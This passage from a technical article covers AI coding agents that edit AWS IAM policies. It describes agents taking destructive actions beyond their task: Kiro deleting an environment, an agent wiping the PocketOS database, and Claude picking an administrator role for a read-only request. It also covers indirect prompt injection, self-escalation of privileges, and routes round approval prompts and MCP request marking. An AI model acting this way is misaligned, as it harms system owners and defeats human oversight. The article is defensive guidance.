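  "Action": ["iam:CreateRole", "iam:PutRolePolicy"],
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

Suppose a developer asks the agent to set up the upload function, and it writes the exact two-action policy described earlier. That policy limits the function but not the agent, which could use its next request to give its own role permission to perform every action on every resource ("*" on "*"). As the technical blog Barking Iguana explains, nothing in an identity's policy stops its holder from combining permissions like the agent's to become an administrator.

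An agent has a set of permissions now, S, and R is the set of all permissions it could obtain by changing policies. An agent that can only edit files in a repository can't add to its own permissions as long as someone rejects the bad policies it proposes. For the agent in the example, R includes everything the organisation's limits permit. The overpermissioning factor measures only S, so it is a poor guide to how dangerous this agent is.

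If the application's upload-role is too broad, the extra permissions matter when an intruder takes over the upload function. But when the agent's own role is too broad, the agent can misuse the extra permissions on its next task, and so can anyone who influences it.

An agent that applies the policies it writes may be able to use the permissions it grants to other roles. For example, if it can edit upload-role's policy and replace the code of the function that runs as upload-role, it can use any permission it gives that role. The roles the agent manages therefore need limits, in addition to a narrow policy for the agent itself.

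An AWS workshop shows how easily an agent can gain control of its own restrictions. Participants ask their coding agent to write and attach a policy that stops it from deleting S3 files through AWS's MCP server, which lets agents send requests to AWS. If the policy already exists, the workshop suggests asking the agent to create a new version of it. An agent with permission to do that could also create a version without the restriction. This is fine for a lesson, but on a live system someone other than the agent should control the policy.

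### Mistakes and planted instructions

An agent may write a broad policy by mistake, for instance because a wildcard is the quickest fix for an access-denied error. It may also follow instructions that an attacker has planted. *KedgeFlow* (2026), which proposes a control system for agents, describes this as indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions in something the agent reads, such as a support ticket, a log or a tool's response. A web page or a file in a code repository can also contain such instructions. If the agent has credentials for a live system, it can use them to carry out the attacker's instructions.

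Ordinary mistakes and attacks need different tests. A rule against wildcards should catch many mistakes, but an attacker can ask for a policy that passes it. For example, a trust policy that names the attacker's AWS account contains no wildcard and would let the attacker assume the role from outside the company.

Attackers have already tried to misuse an agent's cloud access. NHI Mgmt Group, which covers machine identity security, describes a 2025 attack on the Amazon Q Developer extension, an AWS coding tool. An overly broad token in a build system let the attacker distribute a prompt with instructions for the agent to wipe files and AWS resources.

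Newer agents resist many planted instructions, according to a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar mode and 19.03% when it had full access. The attacks aimed at harms such as data theft and fraud, so the rates may not apply to IAM changes. Zero successes in 720 attempts also doesn't rule out a success rate of a few per thousand, which could still matter because an attacker can plant the same text in many places.

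A repository might also contain files meant to change the agent's safety settings. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that auto mode ignores its approval rules in a repository's settings files, because an untrusted project could otherwise approve its own actions. But the model that checks actions does read CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that can also come from the repository, so a malicious project may still be able to influence that model's decisions.

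### Incidents involving agents' permissions

The best-known incident happened at AWS in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a customer-facing system. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment, which caused a 13-hour interruption. According to the Financial Times, AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and the engineers didn't need a second person's approval.

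Amazon disputes that AI was the cause. It blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and says a misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any tool or a manual change. It says the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking AWS spending, in one of 39 regions. The company told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

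Both accounts describe the access as too broad, and they differ mainly on whether to blame the agent. Neither says Kiro changed an IAM policy. A role without permission to delete the environment would have prevented the interruption, whether Kiro or the engineer decided to delete it.

After the incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. The Decoder says this fits poorly with the claim of user error, but a company could reasonably require peer review after a purely human mistake too. The newspaper also reported a second incident, involving Amazon Q Developer. Amazon told the newspaper that this incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, and it calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

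Later outages in Amazon's wider business raised the same dispute. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that the reference was removed before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon says that only one incident involved AI, and that its systems had let an engineering team's error have too broad an effect. Fortune doesn't report whether an agent's permissions played a part.

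In an incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, the agent's access was clearly too broad. According to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem in a test environment. It used an API token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, which erased the live database and its backups. The token was meant for a limited purpose but gave broad access to Railway, according to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*. The agent therefore didn't need to change any permissions. Railway later recovered the data and changed its API so that customers can undo a deletion for 48 hours.

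Default roles can also give agents too much access. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, found that the default role for agents on AWS's AgentCore service let an agent read or alter the stored memory of any other agent in the account if it knew the memory's identifier. The finding came from research, not from an attack.

Anthropic describes the closest case to an agent writing an overly broad policy. An employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrator control of the account. Auto mode blocked the change because the role didn't match the request. Anthropic uses the case to promote auto mode and doesn't publish the commands.

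| Case | Who chose the excessive access | Did the agent change permissions? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, December 2025 | People at AWS, by Amazon's account | Neither account says so |
| PocketOS | People at PocketOS or Railway | No |
| AgentCore default role | AWS | No |
| Anthropic billing request | The agent | It tried to, but auto mode blocked it |

Companies may not disclose smaller mistakes, and a broad policy that causes no visible harm can go unnoticed for years. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that agents rarely write overly broad ones.

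### Separate permissions to propose and apply

The simplest defence is to let an agent propose a policy but not apply it. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends separate permissions for the two steps. The agent can open the change and run the plan to preview its effects. Once approved, the change goes through the same pipeline as a human engineer's.

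On AWS, this means the pipeline's role can write policies and the agent's role can't. The agent also must not be able to take on the pipeline's role, or to change the pipeline's instructions without review. Otherwise, it could remove the approval step or add a command that uses the pipeline's permissions.

The pipeline can also test whether the new policy allows anything the old one refused. In an interview for *SecurityWeek*'s *Silent Drift*, security engineer Vatsal Gupta says that companies should test model-written policies before enforcing them, not only check that they compile. The test can automatically approve changes that keep or reduce access, so a person reviews only those that add access. If the test uses a fixed reference policy, the agent must not be able to edit that policy.

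The main drawback is waiting for reviewers. The archiving program described earlier needed five repairs, which could require five pull requests. A company can avoid most of this delay by giving the agent a separate test account without real data, where it can work through the errors before submitting one policy for review. AWS's *Controlling Builder Team Access to Development Environments* describes a similar arrangement for human teams, who can work freely in a development account within limits that typically only the cloud security team can change.

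Reviews also depend on people paying attention. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment that Anthropic paid for, a research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

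The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than engineers changing a system they depend on. But the results suggest that asking for approval of every small change is a poor safeguard. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They probably rejected some plans over quality rather than safety, but the difference suggests that people read a whole plan more carefully. An approval prompt also may not show what the user is approving. In 2026, Wiz researchers found several tools whose prompts showed a harmless file name while the agent was about to change a sensitive file elsewhere, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*.

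Auto mode uses an automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, and it blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). By default, it also blocks an agent from granting IAM permissions unless the user has specifically asked for that change. A general request to fix an access-denied error would probably not count. But even after Anthropic improved the reviewer, it missed 7% of a set of artificial attacks, and a developer can add exceptions that override some of Anthropic's rules. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

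Auto mode also covers only actions that go through Claude Code. AWS would accept the same policy change from another program with the same credentials. Limiting the permissions of the agent's role is a firmer safeguard, because AWS enforces those limits whichever program sends the request.

### A ceiling the agent can't change

Some companies will still want agents to create roles without waiting for approval. They can limit those roles with a permissions boundary, a policy that sets the most a role can do. According to AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, a role with a boundary can perform only the actions that both its own policy and the boundary allow. The agent therefore can't take the role beyond the boundary by changing the role's policy.

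AWS publishes sample statements that require a boundary on every new role and prevent anyone from removing or editing it. An agent's policy based on them could look like this:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["iam:CreateRole", "iam:PutRolePolicy"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/app/*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": {
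          "iam:PermissionsBoundary":
            "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:policy/app-ceiling"
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "iam:DeleteRolePermissionsBoundary",
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "iam:CreatePolicyVersion",
        "iam:DeletePolicyVersion",
        "iam:SetDefaultPolicyVersion"
      ],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:policy/app-ceiling"
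    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement lets the agent create roles and write their policies only if the roles have the boundary `app-ceiling`. The other statements stop the agent from removing the boundary or changing what it allows, even if another policy permits those actions.

Suppose app-ceiling allows storing files in the example-uploads bucket, deleting files from it, and using the bucket's encryption key. The table shows what a role could do under different policies the agent might write.

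| Policy the agent writes | What the role can do |
|---|---|
| The exact upload policy | Upload files to the bucket |
| s3:* on "*" | Delete files from the bucket; uploads fail because the KMS permission is missing |
| "*" on "*" | Upload files to the bucket and delete them |
| Permission to send messages to a queue | Nothing |

The full wildcard would normally make the role an administrator, but here it adds only the ability to delete files from one bucket. AWS's *Creating a permissions boundary* relies on the same effect, using a boundary to limit a deployment role that has AdministratorAccess. A reviewer who looked only at the role's permissions policy would greatly overestimate what the role can do.

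A boundary limits what a role can do but not who can use it, so an agent that creates a role could write a trust policy that admits another company's account. It also doesn't affect existing roles without a boundary. An agent with iam:PassRole on every role could still give the account-setup role to a new function, so the company also needs the limits on roles and functions described earlier.

Someone has to decide what the boundary allows and update it when applications need something new. In the last row of the table, the agent wrote a correct policy, but the program would fail until an administrator changed the boundary. A boundary that covers many applications avoids some of these delays, but it lets the agent give each application access to the others' data.

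AWS also lets companies set limits that apply only to requests from agents. AWS marks each request that comes through its managed MCP servers, and a policy can deny marked requests. A company could use this to let engineers edit policies while blocking their agents from doing so. But according to the AWS troubleshooting guide, the MCP server uses the developer's own credentials, so an agent that can also run shell commands could use them to send the same request from the shell, without the mark.

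Companies need to maintain such rules as AWS changes its services. The guide warns that older Deny policies that used special actions for the MCP server no longer block access.

### Short-lived credentials

Credentials that expire give a thief or a misdirected agent less time to use them. *OpenKedge* (2026) proposes issuing them for one approved task at a time:

1. The agent submits a proposed change instead of sending it to AWS.
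2. A separate system checks the proposal against the current state of the infrastructure.
3. If it approves, the system issues temporary credentials with a session policy that covers only the resource in the proposal.
4. The agent makes the change with those credentials.

This works well for a request such as shutting down a server, where most of the danger lies in choosing the wrong server. *KedgeFlow* describes such a case, in which an agent with approval to take a test machine out of service uses the permission on a production database machine instead. For an IAM change, naming the resource isn't enough. Credentials that allow iam:PutRolePolicy only on upload-role stop the agent from editing other roles, but the agent can still give upload-role a policy that allows every action on every resource. To prevent that, the system itself would need to apply the approved policy text or put a permissions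 boundary on the role.

A policy change can also outlast the credentials used to make it. If an agent has ten minutes of access and attaches AdministratorAccess to a role, the role keeps those permissions after the agent's access expires. An access key created in that time would keep working too.

Issuing credentials for each task requires another system that itself needs broad access. Thakker warns that a proxy which adds credentials to an agent's requests "concentrates" the agent's authority instead of removing it. If the proxy adds credentials to any request it receives, someone who plants an instruction for the agent can use the proxy as easily as the agent can. He also advises checking for a refresh token alongside a short-lived credential, because the agent could use the token to keep obtaining new credentials.

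### Alerts on policy changes

An alert can shorten the time a bad policy stays in force, though it can't prevent the change. CloudTrail records policy changes, so a company could alert its security team whenever an agent makes one. If agents edit policies all day, the team will receive too many alerts to read carefully. The company could reserve urgent alerts for changes to the agent's own role, the pipeline's role, a permissions boundary or a trust policy.

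There may be little time to respond. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* describes an attack, observed by the security company Sysdig, in which the intruder found AWS keys in a public bucket and used language models for help. They inserted code into an existing Lambda function to create access keys for an administrator, and gained full control in under ten minutes.

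Reversing a policy change also doesn't undo what someone did with the access it granted. An engineer can quickly remove s3:* from a role but can't take back data that an intruder has already copied. Deleted files are easier to protect, since a delay before deletion becomes permanent, like Railway's 48 hours, gives people time to restore them.

The team also needs to know whether a person or an agent made the change. If an agent uses an engineer's login, the log shows only the engineer. Thakker recommends giving each agent its own identity and attaching the engineer's identity to requests the agent makes for that engineer. The agent can then do only what both are allowed to do, and the log shows both identities. The security team can also disable the agent without locking the engineer out. But the company has to set up and maintain an identity for every agent, and each identity needs its own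 policy, which could also be too broad.
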